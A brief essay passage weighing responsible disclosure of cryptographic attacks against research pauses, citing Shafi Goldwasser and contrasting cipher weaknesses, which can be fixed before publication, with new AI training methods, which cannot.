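The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mainly delay the people trying to repair the weaknesses. The agency's worry is also reasonable, because publishing an attack before engineers have replaced the vulnerable system could expose everyone who uses it.

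Temporary secrecy suits a weakness in a cipher better than a new training method. Once engineers have replaced the cipher, researchers can publish the attack with little risk. No similar fix exists for a more efficient way to train models, so a laboratory that wanted to prevent its use would have to keep it secret until someone else discovered it.
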